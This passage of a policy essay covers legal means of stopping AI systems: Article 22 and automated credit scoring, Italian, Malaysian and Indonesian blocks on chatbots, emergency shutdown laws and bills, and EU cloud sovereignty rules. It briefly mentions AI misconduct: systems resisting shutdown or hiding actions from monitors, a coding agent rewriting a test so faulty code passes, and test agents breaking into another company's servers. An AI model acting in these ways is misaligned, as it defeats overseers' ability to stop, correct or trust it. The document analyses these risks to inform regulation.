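A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

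The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. In the experience of the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

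This reasoning would cover an outside company that sold the German lender a score for each applicant. It fits the American developer less well, because when a company only runs a model on a customer's instructions, data-protection law usually holds the customer responsible, which here is the lender. If the lender's loan officers approve nearly all of the model's recommendations, the lender would have trouble showing that the officers make the decisions.

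Article 22 also protects the applicants in São Paulo, because the GDPR covers personal data that a company processes through its German business, wherever the people concerned live. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, describes a right under the AI Act to an explanation of high-risk decisions, but the Act covers affected people "located in the Union", which probably excludes the applicants.

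A lender forbidden to rely solely on a model could still run it for advice, as long as people actually made the decisions. If a proper review takes ten minutes, a thousand applications a day would require about 167 hours of work, or 21 full-time employees. Without enough staff, the lender would have to slow or stop its lending. The regulator may want that, but it would also hurt applicants who should have received loans.

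Data-protection authorities can also ban a company from processing personal data. Such a ban would stop a loan agent from deciding applications, because it could no longer read them. Italy has used this power against several chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, so the Garante did not need Italian internet providers to block it.

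The Garante then listed what OpenAI had to change. The company published more information, offered a way to object to training and added an age check. It restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the block. In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the decision.

Many users didn't wait for the ban to end. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through another country, so a website that blocks visitors by location lets them in. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that interest in such tools rose markedly during the ban. They also estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. People who depended on ChatGPT had apparently found another way to use it or gone back to working without it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used a closely related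 OpenAI model, remained available throughout.

The Garante asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer unsatisfactory and, on 30 January 2025, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which kept new users from installing it on their phones. According to news reports at the time, the website still worked. The Garante had no control over servers in China, and a fine would be hard to collect from companies that denied operating in Italy.

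DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so people in Italy could run their own copies, and Microsoft had begun offering R1 through its cloud service. Using R1 in these ways didn't really evade the order, because the Garante was worried about Italians' data going to the two Chinese companies, and running the model elsewhere avoided that. The order would have achieved very little if the Garante had been worried about the model's answers instead.

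### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In January 2026, governments in several regions condemned Grok because users were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

Indonesia's communications ministry acted on 10 January. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Marketing-Interactive, 2026). The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems.

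The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission followed a day later, temporarily blocking access to Grok after an exchange with X. The commission thought X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report bad images and did not address the tool's design, as Marketing-Interactive also reports. It said it would restore access only once X had effective safeguards, according to The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026).

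The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, treating the images as a cybercrime. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, points out that all three governments presented their restrictions as conditional. They wanted X to change Grok and then return.

Malaysia's block on Grok was technically simple. When someone types a website's name, their internet provider normally looks up its numerical address, and the provider can refuse to return the address of a blocked site. Users can get around this with a VPN or by changing one setting on their phone or computer. The Guardian reported that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok during the blocks, including through X, which stayed online.

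Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after nearly two weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that X had agreed to safety measures and that the authorities promised to watch it closely. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X made written commitments. A ministry official, quoted by APSN (2026), called these commitments "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

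| Order | Who carried it out | Duration | What people could still use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | Four weeks | ChatGPT through a VPN; Bing | OpenAI made changes and returned |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | App stores had removed the app before the order | No end date set | The website; copies of the open-weight model | The companies denied that EU law applied to them |
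| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Internet providers | Three weeks | Grok through X or a VPN | X gave written commitments |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Internet providers | Nearly two weeks | Grok through X or a VPN | X agreed to safety measures |

The blocks did not keep determined users away from Grok, but X still made concessions. In mid-January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The two countries were not the only source of pressure, because British, European and American authorities were also investigating or threatening to.

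The European Commission opened its own Grok investigation that month under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms. At the time, the AI Act did not specifically ban such images. A ban that took effect in December 2026 covers systems designed to make them and systems that lack adequate safeguards and could foreseeably make them.

### Leverage over a foreign supplier

OpenAI and X wanted to keep their users in these countries, and each could satisfy the regulator by changing its product. A supplier that earns little in a country may prefer to leave. One that has no business there can ignore the order, and the state may be unable to collect any fine it imposes.

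Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU, says EU data-protection law does not apply to it. It collected billions of photographs from the internet, including some of Europeans, and sells a tool that identifies people by their faces. Data-protection authorities in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €100 million in total and ordered it to stop. When the Dutch authority imposed its fine of €30.5 million in 2024, it said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

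European authorities have found it much easier to act against Clearview's customers than against the company. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organisation using it would be breaking the law. Clearview's system still runs in the United States and still holds images of Europeans' faces, but European police forces cannot openly use it.

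Local deployers are easier to stop than private individuals. A student can use a VPN to reach a banned chatbot with little risk, but a bank needs contracts and invoices and has to show its auditors how it makes decisions, so it would struggle to hide its use of a banned model from its regulator for long. An order to a country's banks may therefore work well even if everyone else can still easily reach the model.

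Blocking the model would not affect the loan agent, because Brazilian internet providers carry none of the traffic between the program in Frankfurt and the servers in Ireland. Brazil could instead block the lender's website, which would keep out most new applicants, and order the payment service to stop paying out.

Even then, the lender could keep deciding applications it had already received and use the same agent on borrowers in Portugal. Brazil would need a German regulator's help to have the refusals reconsidered. The developer could keep serving its other customers without hearing about the dispute. EU governments hope the proposed cloud sovereignty rules will give them more control over the systems they use. Some courts have tried to make their orders apply worldwide.

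## Laws that would let a government order an emergency shutdown

The United States restricted Fable 5 under export-control law, and Italy acted against ChatGPT under data-protection law. Neither law was meant for an AI system that is malfunctioning or out of control. A few countries now give officials a separate power to order an emergency shutdown, and members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have proposed similar powers.

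These laws and bills differ in who gives the order, whom it binds, which systems it covers, what has to happen first and who can review it. Perez found none that specifies who may let a stopped system run again, or what evidence that person would need.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez found that, by his criteria, only seven of forty AI governance instruments contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. He counted provisions that give a public authority the power to order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require a system to have a built-in means of halting. He also counted orders to end a violation if obeying them might mean taking the service down. He excluded measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else, and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving.

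The seven are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The total of forty makes them look rarer than they are. Thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, so similar that Perez gives them a single row in his chart. Counting them as one law would reduce the total to 28. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which are voluntary and so could hardly contain a binding rule.

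The count of seven emergency powers is also generous. The Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for other licensees. Perez finds only two provisions, one in Korea and one in Vietnam, that let officials act on a danger they have identified themselves. Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, on compliant but dangerous systems, is arguably a third, though regulators must complete an evaluation before using it.

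Voluntary commitments do little to fill the gap. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for halting a system. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies under which they may delay or withhold a new model, but none commits the company to keeping a means of stopping a model already in service. Microsoft's standard directs developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long that would take, but does not require them to make a rollback possible.

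### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020, in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can "request" a shutdown from a company that develops, uses or provides the technology, if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. But the company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

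The same article does much less to ensure that companies can comply. The science minister may publish minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. An agency could therefore send a valid request to a company that cannot stop its system quickly, and the company might offer that as good cause for not complying. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for funding research into how to implement the shutdown function, which suggests that the government has not yet worked this out.

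Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency. If an agent were interfering with hospital equipment, the health and science ministries might each wait for the other to act, or send conflicting requests. One advantage of the arrangement is that whichever agency notices the danger first can act without persuading another.

The loan agent could pay millions to fraudsters without endangering anyone's life, so Article 60 would not cover it. Under the 2026 law, the science minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation has found a violation. Such an order might mean suspending a service.

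Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly than any other national instrument in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident. State agencies can require a temporary suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

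A transitional rule gives Vietnamese officials broader power over older systems than over new ones. Systems already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. In the meantime, the state authority can request that one be stopped if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has happened.

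Chinese regulators have been able to suspend generative AI services since August 2023. They normally start with a warning or an order to correct a violation, and can order a suspension if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. If the service comes from abroad, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical" measures, which presumably means blocking it.

Rules that took effect in July 2026 cover human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. Separate, non-binding guidelines from May 2026 advise companies to maintain human control and set up ways to intervene in an emergency.

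Perez describes the Chinese measures as designed mainly to control information. They could still help in an emergency, because an order to suspend a chatbot works the same way whether the chatbot has been spreading banned content or encouraging suicide. Such an order would be less effective against an AI agent that has already obtained credentials for other companies' systems.

### The American bills

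California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. A bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

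Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents. Neither law lets the office that receives these reports interrupt the model.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act in the US Senate. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it because he feared that an open-ended requirement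 would affect search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would give government officials a much larger role. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the homeland security secretary could order a company to act in proportion to an incident after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

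The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company would have to obey if it operates such a system, offers it to others over the internet and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would need the technical means to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
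- shut the system down completely.

The company would carry out the order with its own controls. Officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check this, by audit or inspection if necessary.

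In the loan example, only the American developer would have to obey. The bill would not cover the German lender, which uses the model for its own loans and does not offer it to anyone else, or the operator of the Irish servers, if it only rents out machines.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for ending it.

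Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days. But the bill excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency could escape the penalty by repairing the mechanism a few weeks later.

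| | Korea, Article 60 | Vietnam, AI law | China, 2023 measures | US, AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | In force | Bill |
| Who orders | Head of any central government agency | State agencies responsible for AI | Relevant regulators | Homeland security secretary |
| Whom it binds | Developers, users and providers | Developers and providers | Service providers | Companies that offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
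| Which systems | "Intelligent information technology" | AI systems | Generative AI services | Systems developed with over $100 million of computing power |
| Trigger | Imminent harm to life or body | Serious incident; for older systems, a risk of serious harm | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Listed incidents, including loss of control |
| Review in the provision itself | Company can refuse for good cause | None | None | Reconsideration and a federal appeals court |
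| When operation may resume | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Neither American bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by then.

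### What would justify an American order

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use it, but its answer about when is less satisfactory.

The bill lists four kinds of incident: a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism; its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; or, in a "loss-of-control scenario", it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

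Officials could apply the death and damage thresholds fairly easily, but only after a disaster. The loss-of-control category could apply much earlier, but it is very broad. The bill gives some serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the category to them. Read literally, the category would include a coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program appears to pass. An order must be proportionate, which should prevent officials from shutting down a company's whole service over this, but they would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

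Perez makes the opposite criticism, that the bill reacts to past incidents when it should address imminent harm. This criticism is right about the deaths and damage, but less so about concealment and sabotage, which a company might detect before anyone was hurt. A more precise trigger would combine the two concerns, perhaps by requiring evidence that a system is acting outside its operator's control and is likely to cause serious harm soon.

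The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to its best-known supporting example, the intrusion into Hugging Face. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the intrusion as a reason for the law, but OpenAI's agents were undergoing a test when they broke out. The government could argue that this no longer counted as a test once the agents reached another company's servers, and OpenAI could argue that it still did. The drafters may not have considered this question, since the sponsors' text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

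Officials would also have to learn of an emergency in time to order a shutdown. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, a deadline better suited to an investigation than an emergency. California's reporting law also normally allows 15 days, while New York's will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and Congress could easily add the same rule to the bill.

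### Wrongful and excessive orders

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company or silence its users. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, an official might try to have a critic's account suspended on that ground, although a court could find the order disproportionate.

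The bill would still constrain officials more than the export-control law behind the June order. They would have to determine that a listed incident had occurred, report to Congress and defend their order before an appeals court. The Commerce Department, by contrast, left most of its reasoning out of its June letter.

But these limits would apply only to orders under the new law. If officials could not show that a covered incident had occurred, they could still try an export-control letter. A Congress worried about abuse would have to put similar limits on the export power, or make the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown of an American model.

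Only the company that receives an order can challenge it. If the American developer chose not to, the German lender could not ask the secretary to reconsider, even if the lender's agent had done nothing wrong. A developer that petitioned after 48 hours and waited five days for a reply would lose a week of service even if it won.

An order might also be forged, and a criminal has more identities to imitate when more people can stop a system. Perez therefore wants the company to authenticate every stop command and verify that the sender has authority to give it, using a mechanism that the agent can neither judge nor disable. The AI Kill Switch Act has no penalty for an official who orders a shutdown without cause, although there is a precedent for one on some railways, where pulling a train's emergency alarm without reasonable cause is an offence.

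### Services that depend on the model

A justified shutdown order can still do a lot of harm. TechRepublic describes the risk to businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent cases, a sudden shutdown might be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for the harm a shutdown could cause. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. But the clause on emergency orders only requires action to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown, which seems a serious omission.

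This danger is a reason to require more precise controls, such as the user checks that Anthropic lacked in June. If a company can suspend one account or disable one capability, officials can order that instead of a full shutdown. Without a legal requirement, some companies may build only a way to shut down the whole system, and officials will have to choose between using it and doing nothing.

Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption. Rules for each sector would set that minimum, such as enough capacity to authorise payments or keep water flowing. He also wants the supervising authority to plan how it would work without the systems it may order stopped. Otherwise, an agency that uses a model to analyse incidents would have a reason to hesitate before shutting that model down.

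### Systems beyond the order's reach

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones have proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create emergency powers over AI. The government has objected that a model can be hosted elsewhere. Perez found no binding AI statute in Britain as of July 2026.

As the loan example showed, this objection is strong against an order to a data centre but much weaker against an order to the developer. That helps the United States more than Britain, because most leading developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

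Even an order to a British data centre would stop an agent that cannot copy itself, or one whose careless deployer has no plan to move it. A large supplier might also obey to keep its British customers, as OpenAI did in Italy. The British objection shows that a domestic shutdown power would sometimes fail, but that does not justify having none.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now publishes forecasts about AI, has raised the related problem that a national kill switch does not reach foreign systems. The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions do not mention nationality, so a Chinese company with enough revenue could meet them. But the United States would struggle to collect penalties of $20 million a day from a company with no American assets. A developer that publishes its model weights but offers no hosted service would fall outside the definition unless the secretary changed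 it.

DW, the German broadcaster, adds that even an enacted law would depend on profit-driven companies cooperating. This is true of most regulation, and fines and inspections exist to deal with it. Supporters of the bill also think companies have their own reasons to cooperate. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, who argues that developers who can stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier markets.

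Beall is probably right about customers such as banks, which already have to manage operational risks. But the bill would change little if the market rewarded good shutdown controls everywhere. It would make the most difference to a company whose customers don't ask about shutdown, or whose engineers find the controls inconvenient.

### Stopping points, evidence and infrastructure

Several companies may have to act to halt an agent, so Perez's own proposal would require whoever controls each stopping point, from the model to the agent's tools and servers, to maintain a way to stop the agent and to use it when ordered. Before deployment, these companies would agree on an interruption plan that binds all of them.

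At present, cooperation in an emergency shutdown would mostly be voluntary. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

For the loan agent, a plan might make the lender responsible for stopping new applications and the payment service responsible for holding payouts. If the lender failed to act within ten minutes, the developer would have to cut off the lender's key. Agreeing on such a plan would take time and money, so a sensible law would require one only for agents that can do serious damage, and not for a program that books meeting rooms.

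Officials would also need better evidence. The EU's AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first and the regulator afterwards. Perez would require the deployer to inform both at once. He would also give deployers access to the provider's testing records, and require regulators to evaluate credible evidence from deployers and issue a reasoned decision by a fixed deadline.

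Outside evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models and the developer's tests, contest the findings and get answers from the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have made only voluntary promises to admit independent evaluators. These rights would make it harder for a developer to be the sole judge of its own model. They would help less against a lender that profits from unlawful loan refusals, because the evidence is in the lender's own files. California and Connecticut protect some whistleblowers at frontier developers, but those laws would not protect a loan officer in Frankfurt.

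Perez suggests delaying some actions that are hard to reverse, because a stop can come too late. If the Brazilian payment service held each loan for two hours before releasing the money, an order within that time could still prevent the payment, but honest borrowers would also have to wait. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and allow exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

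His most ambitious idea is a public emergency power over infrastructure, which no instrument in his survey provides. The agency overseeing an AI system could order cloud companies, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity if this was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary. It would also set the conditions for resuming the activity and name who could certify that the company had met them. Affected companies could seek prompt review.

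This would fix several faults in the AI Kill Switch Act. An official could act before the damage was done, and could order the shutdown of a rogue agent running on rented machines even if its deployer earns far less than $500 million. Because the order would expire, officials would have to justify a long shutdown, rather than the company having to challenge it.

The difficulty is specifying which activity to stop. A cloud company can see which customer rents a server, but usually not which program on it is approving loans. It might have to switch off the whole server to stop one agent, unless the deployer had agreed in advance to label its agents or run them separately. The power would also apply only within the state's jurisdiction, so a German order would not reach the servers in Ireland.

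## What hosting AI at home changes

Brazil can stop the German lender's payments, and Italy got OpenAI to block its chatbot there. But neither country could keep a foreign model running if the supplier's government ordered the supplier to withdraw it. Governments that fear such an order often want the servers in their own countries.

Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, said in June 2026 that a new package of laws should ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (quoted in Chavez). Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on American orders nine days after the Commission published the package. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the withdrawal did more for the European plans than any official statement could have.

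A country can more easily stop an AI system hosted on local servers, because the country's officials can enter the building. Local hosting does much less to prevent a foreign company from stopping the system remotely. Whether a foreign company can do so depends on who operates the servers and what the operator still needs from abroad.

### Four ways to run the lender's model

Suppose Germany wants more control over the model the lender uses. The lender could keep using the American developer's service over the internet, or use the same model in a Frankfurt data centre that an American cloud company owns. A German firm could run a licensed copy of the model. Or the lender could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

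| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who can keep it running against a US order | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| American service over the internet | The developer and the operator of its servers; Germany can stop only the lender's use of it | Nobody in Germany | The whole service |
| American cloud in Frankfurt | The developer and the cloud company, remotely; German officials, at the building | Nobody in Germany, without the company's control plane | Model, control plane, updates, support, chips |
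| Licensed copy run by a German firm | The German firm and German officials; the supplier too, if the copy depends on a connection to it | The German firm, until it needs something the supplier may no longer provide | Updates, support, new models, chips |
| Open-weight model on the lender's machines | The lender and German officials | The lender | Chips, and any new versions from a foreign developer |

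Moving the model from Ireland to an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt would change little for Germany. German officials could then shut down the servers without Ireland's help, but they could already order the lender to stop using the model. The move would matter more if the company using the model were abroad and ignored German orders, because the servers would then be the only part of the system that German officials could shut down.

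Hosting the AI in Germany would not protect the lender from an American order. The cloud company could shut down the Frankfurt servers through its control plane, perhaps without involving anyone in Germany. If German officials seized the building to prevent this, they would still lack the credentials to manage the machines.

A licensed copy offers more protection. If the German firm runs the copy without any connection to the supplier, the supplier cannot send it a command to stop. The loan agent could not run on a completely disconnected, or "air-gapped", system because it has to send payment instructions to Brazil. But the German firm could let the agent program reach the model and block all traffic from the supplier.

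Software hosted at home still needs updates from its supplier. An update could include code that disables the system, but a firm that refuses updates leaves known security flaws unrepaired. A US order could also forbid the supplier to send updates or renew the licence. If the software checks its licence date, it might shut down once the licence expires, without anyone sending a command. Otherwise the copy would keep working but become less secure over time.

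The US government has sometimes softened such restrictions. For example, it licensed the Chinese company Huawei to keep existing networks running, but Chavez points out that no rule required it to.

The German firm might also give in to pressure. If it buys chips and software from American companies, a threat to those supplies could persuade it to cut off the lender. Microsoft's reported warning to the International Criminal Court would have worked in much the same way.

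### What the American cloud companies offer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google now sell what they call sovereign clouds, and the label covers their AI services too. Chavez describes three rather different approaches:

- AWS has a European Sovereign Cloud with separate governance from its other regions. EU residents operate it, and AWS plans to move gradually to EU citizens only.
- Microsoft promises European oversight of its operations and encryption with keys that customers hold. It has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European services, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to stop.
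- Google sells software controls on its own infrastructure, clouds that local partners run, and a fully air-gapped version for the strictest requirements.

European staff could refuse an American order, but this protects a customer only if nobody outside Europe can carry it out remotely. Microsoft's copy of its code would be useful in a long dispute, but the partners would also need data centres and engineers who know how to run the service, and they would have to prepare long before a cutoff to avoid an interruption. Google's air-gapped version gives the best protection against a remote stop, but it makes updates and outside connections harder.

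Chavez concludes that none of these products can prevent a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. But they can delay one, make it harder to hide and give a customer grounds to challenge it. Even a few weeks' delay could help a hospital that needs to move to another system.

### The EU's proposed cloud law

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would make public bodies choose cloud services partly by how well those services resist foreign control. The proposal counts AI systems that a company hosts and operates remotely as cloud services, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

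The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the proposal's four "assurance levels". The German trade article *Cloud* gives the shares of government data that the Commission expects at levels 1 to 3. For level 4, Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports a Commission estimate of 1% of public services.

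| Level | Who may provide the service | Protection against a foreign stop | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, normally with its infrastructure and customers' data there; foreign owners allowed | No specific requirement | 70% |
| 2 | As level 1, with staff in the EU | A foreign-controlled provider must show that foreign governments and companies cannot disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept | 20% |
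| 3 | A company free of foreign control, with staff who are EU citizens; the Commission can make exceptions for approved countries | Providers from approved countries must meet the level 2 conditions on disruption and sanctions | 9% |
| 4 | A company free of foreign control, with no exceptions | No foreign government or company may have effective control over the software's design, maintenance or development | 1% |

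Most government data would therefore fall under a level that regulates where the servers are but does not require the service to keep running despite a foreign order. This may be reasonable for a library catalogue. Each government would assess its own public services and decide which matter enough to public order to need level 2 or above.

At Levels 2 and 3, a provider using foreign software must also block remote features that could disrupt it, including during updates, and have a plan to move to other software if a foreign government restricts the supplier. These are useful precautions against a hidden off-switch.

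Whether an American-owned provider can reach level 2 depends on how strictly auditors read the criteria. Taken literally, the criteria require the provider to show that it has prevented any possibility of foreign disruption, which Chavez says no American company can guarantee. The lawyers writing for Mondaq nevertheless expect that American companies with separate European operations might reach level 2 or even level 3. For level 2, auditors would have to accept measures that make a cutoff difficult but not impossible.

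Providers would assess themselves for level 1. For the higher levels, they would choose and pay an independent auditor, and a national authority would then decide whether to recognise the service across the EU. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, warned that the proposal could lead to "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". Their draft report, presented on 11 November 2026, calls for common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

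That draft is not Parliament's final position. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have an equal say over the law, according to the European Parliament's procedural summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. Governments would then have a year to assess their services and up to another year to move any that needed a higher level, so a ministry could keep an unsuitable service until about the beginning of 2030.

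The German lender would not have to use a recognised service, because the purchasing rules cover only public bodies. If it is a bank, it could choose to do a similar assessment. The Commission could later require assessments and protective measures from private companies in critical sectors, and it expects companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements.

Public bodies could also buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one offered a reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. A ministry that wants the most capable American model might often qualify for the first exception. *Cloud* reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in a September speech that Europe did not have to develop the most advanced AI itself to gain the most value from it. If Europe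 follows that plan, some of its best AI services will still depend on foreign models.

### The argument over ownership

The Commission says that three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. These foreign companies have to obey their own governments even when they serve Europeans from data centers in Europe. The Commission thinks the sovereign clouds they have launched so far don't solve that problem. Since Europe can't change American law, it can respond by changing which companies its governments buy from.

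Chavez objects that European-owned services would still depend on American chips, software and models. He fears that Europe will spend years and billions of euros on an incomplete solution while its technology falls behind.

He is right about chips. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. The assurance levels do not cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on American chips.

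But losing a chip supplier would hurt Europe much more slowly than losing a running service. Anthropic withdrew its models within about five hours of receiving the June letter. A ban on chip sales would leave the chips already in European data centres working, since nobody has yet deployed chips that need a licence to run. The data centres would struggle to expand or replace broken equipment, but they would probably have months or years to find an alternative. Ownership rules can therefore be worthwhile even if they leave Europe dependent on American technology. Chavez's objection is strongest for a closed model that runs on its developer's own machines, because a European cloud company that only resells access to the model has nothing to keep running after a cutoff.

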